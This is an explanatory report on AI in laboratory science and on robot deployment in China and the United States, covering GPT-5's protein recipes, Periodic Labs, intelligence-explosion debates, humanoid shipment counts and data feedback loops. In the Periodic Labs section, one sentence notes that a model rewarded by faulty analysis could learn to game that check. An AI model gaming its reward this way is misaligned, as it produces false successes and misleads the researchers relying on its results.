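The cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best earlier recipe ($698), and produced 27% more protein per litre. The figures for the earlier recipe come from its published report, not from a side-by-side test. Performance jumped in round 3, but so many things changed at once that we can't tell from the jump how much GPT-5 learned from the experimental results.

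Much of the saving also came from a decision GPT-5 didn't control. Extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used a fixed, smaller amount of each in every well. At the paper's prices, these smaller amounts account for roughly 40 to 50% of the saving. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that produced plenty of protein from them, and it was good at this. Before it saw the paper on the earlier recipe, it had suggested several of the ingredients that made that recipe cheap.

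Of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed, only two were seriously flawed. In one, a unit conversion error filled every well with only glucose and ribose, which made no protein. In a harder test, the team tried a good recipe on 12 other proteins. Six were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory method, and a more sensitive one detected nine.

GPT-5 read the results as files before designing the next batch, so they changed its context and not its weights. The team also published the recipes, which added the results to the human record. Smith and colleagues say the laboratory produced enough data for reinforcement learning, which would change a model's weights.

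### Larger searches

Verdict's *CuspAI launches AI Materials Foundry, raises $450m Series B* reports on a more recent project, in which the British company CuspAI worked with the Finnish chemicals company Kemira. The project screened 300 trillion possible molecular structures and delivered 20 "validated" new candidates in six months, a process that CuspAI says used to take years. If laboratory tests confirmed all 20, this would be a stronger demonstration of discovery than the A-Lab's. But the report doesn't explain what validation involved, or whether the results changed the company's models.

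Radical AI, whose chief science officer also helped lead the A-Lab project, gives a clearer account of its feedback loop. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the company can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day and returns the data to its prediction engine. Returning the data could mean retraining a model or just adding to its database.

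*Human and LLM Collaboration*, published in July 2026, finds that predictions of new materials outpace synthesis by orders of magnitude, and that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery. Finding more candidates by computer can lengthen the queue for the laboratory.

### Training on the laboratory's results

Periodic Labs, an American company founded in 2025, wants to train a model on laboratory results. Its co-founders include Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on the A-Lab paper while at Google. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, Cubuk says that theory and simulation are not enough for solid-state physics, and that he found it difficult to build a laboratory inside a big software company. One of Periodic's goals is to discover new superconductors, materials that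 carry electricity without resistance.

Periodic Labs plans to have robots mix and heat powders, as the A-Lab does, and to use the measured results as the reward in reinforcement learning. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, the hope is that models will develop a form of scientific intuition. Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”* reports that the company launched with $300 million and also intends to collect the negative results that journals rarely print.

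The venture capital firm a16z, which led that investment, argues in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that a researcher who predicts a material's properties and then makes it knows "definitively" whether the prediction was right. The dispute over the A-Lab suggests otherwise, because chemists looked at the same X-ray patterns and disagreed about which materials had formed. A model rewarded by a faulty analysis would learn to make powders that the analysis wrongly counts as successes, just as a robot can learn to pass a bad check.

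Even a correct measurement can mislead a model when used as a reward. Xu and colleagues point out that a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower the score. If a dispenser delivers too little powder and the reaction fails, the model may learn to avoid a good recipe. The laboratory therefore has to record both the model's instructions and what happened.

Another difficulty is how little data physical experiments produce. AlphaProof trained on a hundred million formal proofs. Ginkgo's laboratory tested about 200 recipes a day on average, and would need almost 1,400 years to test a hundred million at that rate. Periodic's models may need far fewer trials, because they can start with the knowledge already in language models, and robots have improved at a task after a few hundred attempts.

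These accounts describe a plan backed by experienced founders and a lot of money. Convincing evidence that it works would be a model that predicts experiments on unfamiliar materials better after training on the laboratory's results than before. In October 2026, days after OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts, Fedus was still arguing for the approach. The headline of 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) gives his view that after mathematics, AI should go to the laboratory.

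### An hour on an instrument, a minute on a computer

Suppose one group runs one-hour experiments on 100 instruments and another runs one-minute software tests on 10,000 machines, both around the clock. The costs per trial in the table are assumed for illustration.

| | Physical experiment | Software test |
|---|---|---|
| Time per trial | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| Trials at once | 100 | 10,000 |
| Trials per day | 2,400 | 14,400,000 |
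| Successive rounds per day | 24 | 1,440 |
| Cost per trial | $10 | $0.01 |
| Cost per day | $24,000 | $144,000 |

The software group runs 6,000 times as many trials as the physical group because its trials are 60 times as fast and it has 100 times as many machines. The physical group could match that total with 600,000 instruments, at a cost of $144 million a day, but it would still have only 24 chances a day to use one result to choose the next experiment. More instruments help only when a researcher has many trials to run that don't depend on each other's results.

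Real laboratories show the same difference. Ginkgo can run thousands of reactions side by side on its plates, so a 20-hour wait doesn't seriously limit the number of trials. OpenAI says that at this scale the cost of the ingredients becomes the limiting factor. But GPT-5 had only five chances to revise its designs in six months.

Waiting for the reactions explains little of that delay, since six consecutive 20-hour incubations take five days. The rest of the time went on tasks such as preparing ingredients, running many batches of plates and improving the process. Better automation could therefore make the cycle much faster without speeding up the chemistry.

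The number of trials is also a poor measure of their value. Millions of software tests can't show how a powder behaves if the software doesn't model the relevant chemistry. Materials scientists also lack the clear yes or no that a mathematician gets from a proof checker, as a co-founder of Discovered Materials says in Fernholz, *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*. The company let AI agents work on five open problems for several days each, and the agents made little progress.

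Reasonably good software predictions make physical trials more valuable. If one candidate in 1,000 works, the laboratory in the example will find two or three a day by testing at random. If screening candidates with software first raises the success rate to one in 20, the laboratory will find 120 a day.

### Would physical experiments slow AI down?

The software-first view depends on how far slow physical work would hold AI back, and forecasters disagree about this. A simple formula shows what is at stake:

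*T* = *R* / *s* + *n* × *t*

*T* is the time a research project takes, *R* is the time people would spend on reasoning and programming without AI, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that part. The project also needs *n* rounds of experiments, each lasting time *t*. Suppose a year-long project consists of six months of reasoning and six month-long rounds of experiments. If AI makes the reasoning 100 times faster, the project still takes just over six months. If AI also chooses experiments so well that three rounds are enough, the project takes about three months.

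People who expect physical experiments to slow progress emphasize *t*, while those who expect software to advance quickly anyway emphasize *n*. The laboratory results don't settle this disagreement, because nobody has reported how many rounds a stronger model would need to match GPT-5's protein recipe under the same conditions.

Many experiments in AI research are digital. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three possible feedback loops, one in which AI improves AI software, one in which it improves chip technology, and one in which it expands chip production. The software loop could run on existing computers, but new chip designs have to wait for factories to produce them, and expanding production means building more factories. The researchers think these slower loops could still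 drive very fast progress later, even if the software loop stalled early.

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett argue against giving research this central role. They say that research depends on experiments and equipment as well as reasoning, and that AI able to do all of a researcher's work could already do most other jobs. In AI research, computing power for experiments may be the scarce resource. Davidson replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that very capable AI researchers could get more out of the same computing power, for example by running smaller and better-chosen experiments.

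Whichever side is right about computing power, slow chemistry experiments and clumsy robots would not directly stop AI from improving its own code. They matter more for making chips, power stations and new materials, and for learning anything that requires physical measurement. AI software could therefore keep improving while physical science stays slow, at least until it needs more hardware than people can build.

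In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Hadshar and Davidson expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots and factories, with the number of robots at first doubling about once a year. That estimate assumes that AI can already do all the mental work and that mines, motor factories and electricity supplies keep up, since the slowest of these would limit how fast the rest could grow.

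Even if the number of capable robots doubled every year, a thousand would take about ten years to become a million and another ten to become a billion. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many there are when the doubling begins.

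## How many robots are at work in China and the United States?

Factories around the world had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Few are the kind of robot that Hadshar and Davidson have in mind when they imagine robots building more robots. A typical industrial robot is an arm that stands in one place and repeats programmed movements, such as welding the same seam on every car door. It would need new tools and programming to fold a cardboard box.

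Their forecast requires machines that can take over most physical jobs. Several companies are trying to build such machines in the shape of a person, and have shipped tens of thousands of humanoids so far. Service robots work for businesses away from the production line, doing jobs such as moving goods around warehouses or cleaning floors. A single total for all robots would consist mostly of factory arms, so it would be a poor guide to how many adaptable robots either country has.

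### Factory arms

The most reliable robot statistics cover industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics, a non-profit trade body, publishes them every year in *World Robotics Industrial Robots*, using data from nearly all the world's suppliers. The federation represents more than 3,000 organisations, including robot makers, and its president, Jane Heffner, is also a vice president at Teradyne Robotics (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Its members benefit from optimism about the market, so its forecasts need more caution than its counts.

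The table combines several of the federation's publications. The installation figures come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and the figures for robots per worker come from *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). The latest national figures for robots in operation are a year older. China's figure comes from *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), and the US figure comes from *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025).

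| Industrial robots | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Installed in 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 |
| Change from 2024 | +20% | +12% |
| Share of world installations in 2025 | 59% | about 6% |
| In operation at the end of 2024 | 2,027,190 | 393,700 |
| Per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2025 | 193 | 323 |
| World rank by robots per employee | 19th | 8th |

At the end of 2024, China had about five times as many industrial robots in operation as the United States, and in 2025 it installed about nine times as many. Adding the 2025 installations to the 2024 totals gives upper limits of about 2.38 million robots in China and 432,000 in the United States. The true numbers are lower because factories also retire robots. They are also uncertain because the federation only estimates how many robots are in operation. Suppliers know how many robots they have delivered but may not know when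 a factory stops using one.

American factories still use more robots per worker than Chinese factories, which employ far more people. The federation's figures imply that China has over 100 million manufacturing employees and the United States 12 or 13 million. The gap is closing, however, as China's robot density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, while North America's rose by about 24%. If China kept installing 354,000 robots a year, retired none and employed the same number of workers, it would reach the current American density in about four years.

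These densities depend on employment statistics as well as robot counts. South Korea ranks first with 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees, down from 1,220 in the federation's German-language release from June 2026, *US-Roboterindustrie wächst zweistellig*. South Korea still installs about 30,000 robots a year, so a change in the data probably explains more of the drop than a loss of robots. The figure for China uses employment data from the country's National Economic Census.

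The two countries also differ in which industries buy the robots. The federation's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) reports that Chinese electronics makers installed 96,400 in 2025, car makers 78,900, and the metal and machinery industry 78,700. In the United States, according to the federation's preliminary count, car makers installed 13,500 of about 38,000, while the food, electronics, and metal and machinery industries each installed around 3,000. Chinese demand is more evenly spread across industries but can change sharply from year to year. Popa reports that installations fell by 37% in food and drink factories, after rising by 86% the year before, and by 92% in textile factories.

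### Warehouse and service robots

Figures for service robots are less complete. In its *Press Releases*, the International Federation of Robotics reports worldwide sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than in 2024. About 117,000 were for transport and logistics. The federation says its service-robot statistics come from a sample that changes each year, so some of the growth could come from a change in which companies were surveyed. The totals also don't show how many of the robots went to China or the United States.

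Amazon has one of the largest robot fleets. In July 2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, counting its warehouses worldwide. That is more than twice the number of industrial robots in all American factories, but the comparison is loose because Amazon's total includes robots outside the United States and may include some that have since been retired. Many of Amazon's robots are low vehicles that carry shelves or carts across a floor designed for them. They don't have to grasp the goods they move, so they need much less of the skill that a box-folding robot has to learn.

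### Two counts of the same half-year

Published counts of humanoids differ by more than a factor of two. The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments in 2025 at nearly 13,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites a March 2026 report that gave about 14,400 for China alone, or 84.7% of the world total.

The counts differ more for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global, a research firm in California, counted roughly 19,100 humanoids worldwide, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, an industry body, counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to Global Times (2026). In the table, an asterisk marks numbers calculated from the published totals and percentages.

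| Count | Period | From China | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 2025 | – | nearly 13,000 |
| Report of March 2026, cited by Liao | 2025 | about 14,400 | about 17,000* |
| Smart Analytics Global | January to June 2026 | over 18,500* | about 19,100 |
| Committee of 100 | January to June 2026 | over 40,000 | over 41,000* |

No source explains the gap. Liao notes that neither the March report nor the committee disclosed how it counted shipments, and warns against comparing the two directly. Growth calculated from the March figure for 2025 and the committee's figure for 2026 would therefore be unreliable. Smart Analytics Global provides a better comparison because it also counted shipments in the first half of 2025. It found 5,100, so by its count shipments nearly quadrupled in a year.

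Different definitions of a humanoid could account for much of the gap. One organisation might require two legs, while another might accept a torso with two arms on a wheeled base. Some might include small machines for classrooms and entertainment. The Chinese company Robot++ sells a humanoid upper body mounted on a chassis that climbs steel walls, which may or may not count. Organisations may also define shipments differently. A robot sent to a dealer or rental company has left the factory but may not have reached a user.

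Smart Analytics Global attributes 8,400 of the robots to AGIBOT and 5,900 to Unitree, together three quarters of its world total. That leaves about 4,200 for all other Chinese makers. If the committee's count includes the same numbers for AGIBOT and Unitree, the other Chinese makers must have shipped at least 25,700, about six times the 4,200 in Smart Analytics Global's count. Smart Analytics Global could have missed many small manufacturers, but a difference this large suggests that the committee also counted other kinds of machine.

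The market shares also suggest that the committee used a broader definition for every country, not only for China. The committee and Smart Analytics Global both give China about 97% of world shipments. If the committee had counted only Chinese robots more generously, its share for China should be noticeably higher. But its figures leave more than 1,000 robots for the rest of the world, compared with fewer than 600 in Smart Analytics Global's count. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the committee might have taken the percentage from someone else's data.

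### Built, shipped, sold and working

Even with an agreed definition, counts of humanoids depend on whether robots are counted when they are built, shipped, sold or put to work. According to Liao, Unitree's stock-market prospectus shows that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215. Nearly 9% of the robots built that year had therefore not become sales, partly because some customers had not formally accepted theirs by the end of the year.

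None of these numbers measures how many robots customers had installed, and an installed robot may not be doing a job that a person would otherwise be paid to do. It could be part of a trial, used for research, or waiting for software. To count humanoids in paid work, a survey would have to ask how many hours they worked, what they completed and how often people had to step in, and the published shipment totals don't include this information.

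A simple count also combines robots with very different prices and uses. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, sold 1,079 units in 2025 in its category for full-size humanoids and related services, for about 820 million yuan. That is roughly 760,000 yuan per unit, or more than $100,000, although the revenue includes services. Unitree launched its small R1 humanoid in July 2025 at 39,900 yuan, about a twentieth as much. A buyer of the R1 may want to program it in a laboratory, while a buyer of the UBTECH machine expects it to carry parts in a factory.

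### Who buys humanoids, and for what?

According to Smart Analytics Global, industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, or over 13,000 robots, up from about 50% a year earlier. This is evidence of a shift in who is buying, but "commercial" could include a robot greeting visitors in a showroom. The percentage also describes the robots' intended use, not the work they went on to do.

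UBTECH's orders came from car manufacturing, other manufacturing, logistics, and centres where robots record training data for AI models. Its Walker S robots have handled, sorted, assembled and inspected parts on trial production lines. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, other companies demonstrated humanoids that picked items off conveyor belts and stacked boxes. Several of these companies told Liao they were working with manufacturers on trials.

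The Committee of 100 is more optimistic, saying that the industry has moved beyond small trials to routine use at scale. Its main evidence is the shipment total, which doesn't show whether the robots are in trials or routine use. Global Times gives more specific examples from the conference. X-Humanoid's Tien Kung 3.0 held a testing device while it checked high-voltage electrical cabinets, and the company says such robots already work in several provinces. A firefighting humanoid closed a gas valve, cut the power and aimed an extinguisher without remote control. This was its first public demonstration, so it doesn't show that any fire service uses one.

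One of the clearest claims of useful work at the conference was about robots that aren't humanoid. Robot++ makes wall-climbing robots that hold on to steel tanks with magnets, grind the coating off the welds and test them for defects. An engineer at the company told Global Times that the robots finish a large spherical tank in four days without scaffolding, while workers take between 15 days and a month. This is the company's own estimate, but unlike shipment figures, it measures completed work. It also suggests that the number of humanoids is a poor measure of how much new work robots can do.

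### American makers

The best-known American makers of humanoids are Figure AI, Agility Robotics and the car company Tesla. Their shipments are small by any count. *China's robot makers shipped 25x more units than U.S. rivals in 2025* (Chan, 2026) implies that American companies shipped about 580 humanoids that year if Chinese makers shipped 14,400, or about 440 if Chinese makers had 85% of Omdia's smaller total. Based on Smart Analytics Global's data, all makers outside China, including those in Europe, Japan and South Korea, shipped fewer than 600 in the first half of 2026.

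RTHK's *China hits back at US import ban on humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Agility's factory in Salem, Oregon, can produce up to 10,000 robots a year. That is more than eight times the annual output of all makers outside China combined, at their rate in the first half of 2026. Figure assembles robots at a plant in San Jose, California, while Tesla's work will involve assembly, not full-scale production. Agility's capacity suggests, at least on paper, that something other than factory space limits American output. It could be demand, reliability, or the supply of parts.

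American humanoids have done work similar to that in Chinese trials. Figure's robots have loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina, and Agility's have moved plastic bins in a warehouse in Georgia. Both jobs involve picking up a familiar object and putting it down in a known place. Because the tasks are so similar, we can't conclude from the difference in shipments that either country's humanoids are more capable.

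### Why China makes so many

China's first advantage is its existing industry. Zhang Feng, who presented the Committee of 100's report, says Chinese manufacturers now make everything from key chips and components to complete robots. Some of the same factories also make motors, batteries, sensors and metal parts for cars and electronic devices. A robot company near these suppliers can get redesigned parts quickly and spread its costs over larger orders, which helps explain how Unitree can sell a humanoid for less than the price of many cars. Companies can then sell cheap robots to buyers, such as university laboratories, that could not afford expensive ones.

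A large home market also helps. Chinese brands sold 195,000 industrial robots in China in 2025, 15% more than the year before, but their market share fell from 57% to 55% because installations of foreign robots grew by 27%. Chinese factories evidently want foreign robots too, so government support for domestic suppliers can't be the whole explanation. The federation also points to an ageing population and a shortage of workers, and expects the Chinese market for industrial robots to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029.

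The Chinese government has promoted robotics for about ten years, and Heffner credits the national robotics strategy with the country's success in modernising its industry. Support for humanoids became more specific in late 2023, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published guidelines calling for mass production by 2025. Central and local governments also share the cost of development. One exhibitor at the Beijing conference was called the National and Local Co-built Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center.

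The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, goes further. It directs AI research towards physical uses and treats robots as a main driver of economic growth, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). This suits the Chinese scientists who see embodiment as a path to AGI, but the plan doesn't depend on their being right, because robots could relieve a shortage of factory workers without making language models smarter.

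Official support can also lead companies to make more robots than customers need. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, warned of a bubble, saying that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and that many of their products were similar. By the end of 2025 UBTECH could make more than 6,000 humanoids a year, over five times as many as it had sold that year. Whether that expansion was sensible depends on whether orders keep growing. Orders from data-collection centres add to the uncertainty, because they depend more on investors' hopes for future robots than on what robots can do now.

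Forecasts differ widely too. An April 2026 item in I-Connect007's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* reports that the research firm TrendForce expected China's output of humanoids to grow by up to 94% that year. Starting from 14,400 robots, that would mean up to about 28,000. Smart Analytics Global has already counted more than 18,500 Chinese robots in six months, and expects about 60,000 worldwide in 2026 and half a million in 2030. Its forecast requires sales to grow by about 70% a year for four years. Hadshar and Davidson's scenario requires even faster growth, and robots much more capable than those in the present trials.

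### What the United States has done

The United States has no comparable robotics plan, and its industry has asked for one. The trade association A3 has proposed to lawmakers a federal robotics office and a national commission to coordinate strategy. It also wants tax incentives, more worker retraining, updated safety standards and a federal commitment to buy American robots. These measures are meant to increase domestic demand and supply, much as China's policies are.

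A bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in March 2026, the American Security Robotics Act, would limit the federal government's use of Chinese ground robots, including humanoids and robot dogs, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Proposed Chinese Robot Ban Is Latest U.S. Tech Sovereignty Move* (2026). In July the House of Representatives passed a defence bill with a similar restriction on the Department of Defense.

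The widest measure came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices that send or receive radio signals. On 28 July 2026 it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security threat. Most electronic devices need an FCC authorization before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get one, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The measure blocks new authorizations, so it doesn't in itself remove robots already at work.

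The FCC's rule applies to foreign-produced robots in general, though news reports mostly describe it as a ban on Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a covered robot moves along the ground, operates at least partly on its own, and contains networked sensors and software. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) lists warehouse robots, pavement delivery robots and heavier household robots among the machines covered. The exclusions include cars, drones, underwater vehicles, regulated medical devices and fixed industrial robots. American factories can therefore still import robot arms, which account for most of the robots counted in US statistics.

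The government's stated reason for the ban is security. Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) quotes its finding of an "unacceptable risk to the national security of the U.S." A mobile robot with cameras and a network connection could plausibly collect information about the building it works in, and a hostile operator might be able to move it. Reuters' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI buildout* (2026) reports that the administration also wants to bring important industries back to the United States. China accused it of protectionism, according to Associated Press' *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The rule covers robots from friendly countries as well as from China, which is consistent with both motives.

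In the short term the restriction will probably reduce the number of humanoids at work in the United States, since it shuts out the companies that make nearly all of the world's humanoids. It could help American companies later by reserving the home market for them. But it also covers robots assembled in the United States if more than 35% of their components come from abroad, according to an administration official cited by RTHK. An American company that builds its robots mostly from Chinese motors, gears and sensors would have to find other suppliers before it could get a new model approved for sale at home.

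## Do robots already in use make the models better?

Chinese makers ship nearly all of the world's humanoids. If the work those robots do continually improved their models, the makers' lead would grow, because better models would increase sales and the additional robots would collect more data. This deployment feedback loop could also be cheap, since customers would be paying for the robots' time, but deploying the robots is only its first step.

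### What the loop requires

Suppose a company rents box-folding robots to 50 warehouses. Their work will demonstrably improve the company's model only if six conditions hold:

1. **Varied tasks.** The robots meet boxes, lighting and mishaps that the model hasn't already mastered.
2. **Recorded sensing and actions.** They store what their sensors detected together with the movement commands at each moment.
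3. **A record of success.** A person or an automatic check marks which boxes came out well and when someone had to step in.
4. **Permission.** The warehouses let the company copy the recordings and train on them.
5. **Retraining.** The company cleans the data, trains the model on them and sends the new version back to the robots.
6. **A measured gain.** The new version does better than an otherwise identical one trained without the recordings.

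The model could still improve if the last condition isn't met, but nobody would know why, because companies also change the model's design, add other data and repair the hardware between versions.

A welding robot usually fails the first condition because it repeats one programmed seam and produces nearly identical recordings. It may also have no learned model to retrain, since an engineer wrote its program. The factory can use the robot's readings to detect that a motor is wearing out, but they contain little that would help another robot fold a box.

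A dancing humanoid moves in more varied ways, but MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a study by a German think tank that specialises in China, notes that such robots are mostly preprogrammed or remotely controlled. A dance also rarely involves handling an object. Dancing may provide some data about balance, but developers can get that elsewhere. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, for example, describes a balance controller trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments.

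### Half a million hours in four days

The potential of a working fleet is enormous. If each of the 19,100 humanoids in Smart Analytics Global's count for the first half of 2026 recorded eight hours a day, together they would produce

19,100 × 8 = 152,800 hours a day,

and would match the 500,000 hours behind GEN-1 in under four days.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, cites an estimate of how many working robots it would take to train a robot model as significant as ChatGPT in its 2026 report on robot training centres, *具身智能训练场研究报告*. The estimate assumes two useful hours per robot a day, which is a more realistic starting point than eight. It also assumes a model with 55 billion parameters that needs 1.1 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, a ratio borrowed from language models. A robot that records eight steps a second,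 at three tokens each, produces 86,400 tokens an hour. At 300 working days a year, 21,200 robots would need a year to produce enough tokens. Nobody knows whether the ratio of tokens to parameters holds for movement.

Many humanoids also don't do ordinary work. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that more than 85% of those deployed in 2025 were used for performances, education, data collection or guided tours. TMTPost's *具身智能，卡在哪* (2026), a Chinese opinion column, cites an IDC figure for the first half of 2026, when about 69% went to research and education, shows and government data centres. Smart Analytics Global estimates that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, which seems to contradict IDC's figures, but the firms may classify the same robot differently. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that AGIBOT's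 X2 is widely used in China's entertainment rental market, and one firm could count those rentals as commercial use while another counts them as performance.

The table applies these assumptions to the 19,100 robots. The last row excludes the 69% in IDC's later figure.

| Assumption | Hours a day | Days to reach 500,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All robots record eight hours | 152,800 | 3.3 |
| All robots record two useful hours | 38,200 | 13 |
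| Only 31% of robots record two useful hours | about 11,800 | 42 |

Even the last row reaches half a million hours in six weeks, so robots standing idle or dancing can't fully explain the shortage of useful data. The shortage must also depend on what the working robots record and who is allowed to use that data.

Most hours of successful work repeat earlier ones, and a robot makes fewer mistakes to learn from as it improves. A robot that packs an item every 30 seconds packs 960 in eight hours. If it fails 1% of the time, it records about ten failures in those eight hours, compared with about one if it fails 0.1% of the time. A large fleet helps by collecting rare failures from many places, but only if those places differ.

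Access to data is another problem. A car maker may not want a supplier to keep video of its production line, and a family may object to recordings of its kitchen. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, report that Chinese developers often struggle to get data from real workplaces. Some have asked the government to open datasets held by its agencies and state-owned companies. PwC's *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026) names the difficulty of feeding data from robots in use back into training as the main obstacle to better models from Chinese makers. According to CAICT, only small pilots have so far returned data from robots at work.

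### A laundromat and a packing line

One of the clearest measurements of the loop comes from a laundromat in San Francisco. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by Weave and Ultra, two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold customers' laundry, and remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. Weave compared two versions of the model π0.6, only one of which included Weave's data in its pretraining. Both versions had further training for the task.

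Adding the data reduced missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50% per full load of laundry. Weave counted a missed grasp only when the robot missed at least twice in a row. With half as many interventions, each specialist could supervise about twice as many robots, if the interventions take as long as before.

This comparison meets the sixth condition better than a comparison of successive models would. Weave also reports that π0.6 worked on its own for more of the time than π0.5, but many things changed between those two models. The evidence for the first comparison comes from Weave itself, which doesn't give the number of loads or say how much of the data came from paid work. Weave measured the gain only on folding laundry, so the result doesn't show whether that work helped the model do anything else.

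Ultra's robots pack online orders in American warehouses, and one worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes in eight hours. A robot could reach that figure without having learned anything from earlier shifts.

Ultra also made a more relevant comparison, in which its robots packed more items per hour when Physical Intelligence included Ultra's data in pretraining. Ultra shows this result only in a chart and doesn't state the size of the gain. When a robot gets stuck, a person takes over, and a recording of the correction can be used to train the next version of the model. Ultra therefore collects the kinds of failures that a fleet is best able to find.

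The two cases suggest that data from customers' robots can improve a general robot model's performance for those customers. Physical Intelligence could test for wider benefits by checking whether Weave's laundry data helped Ultra's robots pack soft bags, or the reverse.

### Figure, Tesla, AGIBOT and UBTECH

The best-known makers of humanoids have published more about their robots' work than about what the models learned from it. Figure's robots spent 11 months at a BMW plant and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel* by Sacra, an investment research firm. The lesson Sacra identifies is about hardware. Problems with the forearm and wrist electronics influenced the design of Figure's next robot.

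Figure's other results also come from sources besides a working fleet. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough to train a robot to handle parcels of different shapes. In September 2026, according to TMTPost, Figure reported that its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of 420 trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. It made the bed in 67% of attempts but tidied the living room in only 40%. The trials are a useful test of how well the model copes with new places, but they include no comparison with a version trained without data from working robots.

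Tesla can use its own factories, so it doesn't need a customer's permission. CAICT reports that Tesla's Optimus robots move battery trays and sort parts at the company's Texas plant and send back data, but it gives no figure for any improvement. The report also describes Tesla workers who wear cameras or control robots remotely, sometimes repeating one simple action for weeks. Those recordings are human demonstrations, so they don't come from the deployment loop.

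AGIBOT has published the most figures of the four, although it gives no trial count for its claim of rapid improvement in a shop. In June 2026 eight of its robots worked around the clock for several days on a tablet production line. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports the company's claim that the first workstation took four months to set up and later ones one or two weeks. Setup may have become faster because the model improved, because the engineers had learned from the first installation, or both.

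AGIBOT also took part in LWD, a research project that updates a model with data from robots as they work. According to CAICT, LWD scored nearly 50% higher on the steps of long tasks than ordinary training on demonstrations. Some of that gain may come from the training method rather than the new data. In another comparison, reported in a TMTPost column, AGIBOT increased its real-robot data from 300 to 30,000 hours, and average success on 100 simple tasks the model hadn't practiced rose from 17.1% to 44.1%. The added data evidently helped, but the column doesn't give the share that came from robots doing useful work.

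MERICS quotes UBTECH's founder as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Such low efficiency would help explain why few customers run them long enough to collect much data. In Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot company Robotera, says a robot should reach about 70 out of 100 before it starts work and improve from there. He says Robotera's parcel-handling robots improved significantly on the job, but gives no figures.

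### China's robot schools

Robots need data before they are good enough to sell, so Chinese governments and companies have built centres where people teach them. CAICT counted more than 70 in operation at the end of June 2026 and another 46 under construction or planned. The research firm Interact Analysis counted 64 in operation in April, according to The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work*. Governments often provide land, money or policy support, while companies usually run the centres.

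A centre typically has around 100 robots in imitation kitchens, shops and factories. Operators steer them by remote control while the system records images, joint positions and sometimes touch. Many centres also record people directly, using head-mounted cameras, sensor gloves, motion-capture suits or hand-held grippers. FreshPlaza's *Chinese robotics data centre uses fruit washing tasks to train AI models* describes a Beijing centre where operators washed fruit 500 times to produce 500 examples.

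The output per robot is modest. A centre in Wuhan employs 70 trainers on eight-hour shifts to train 46 robots and produces about 100 usable hours of data a day, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). That is a little over two hours per robot. If all the trainers work every day, each usable hour takes more than five hours of trainers' time.

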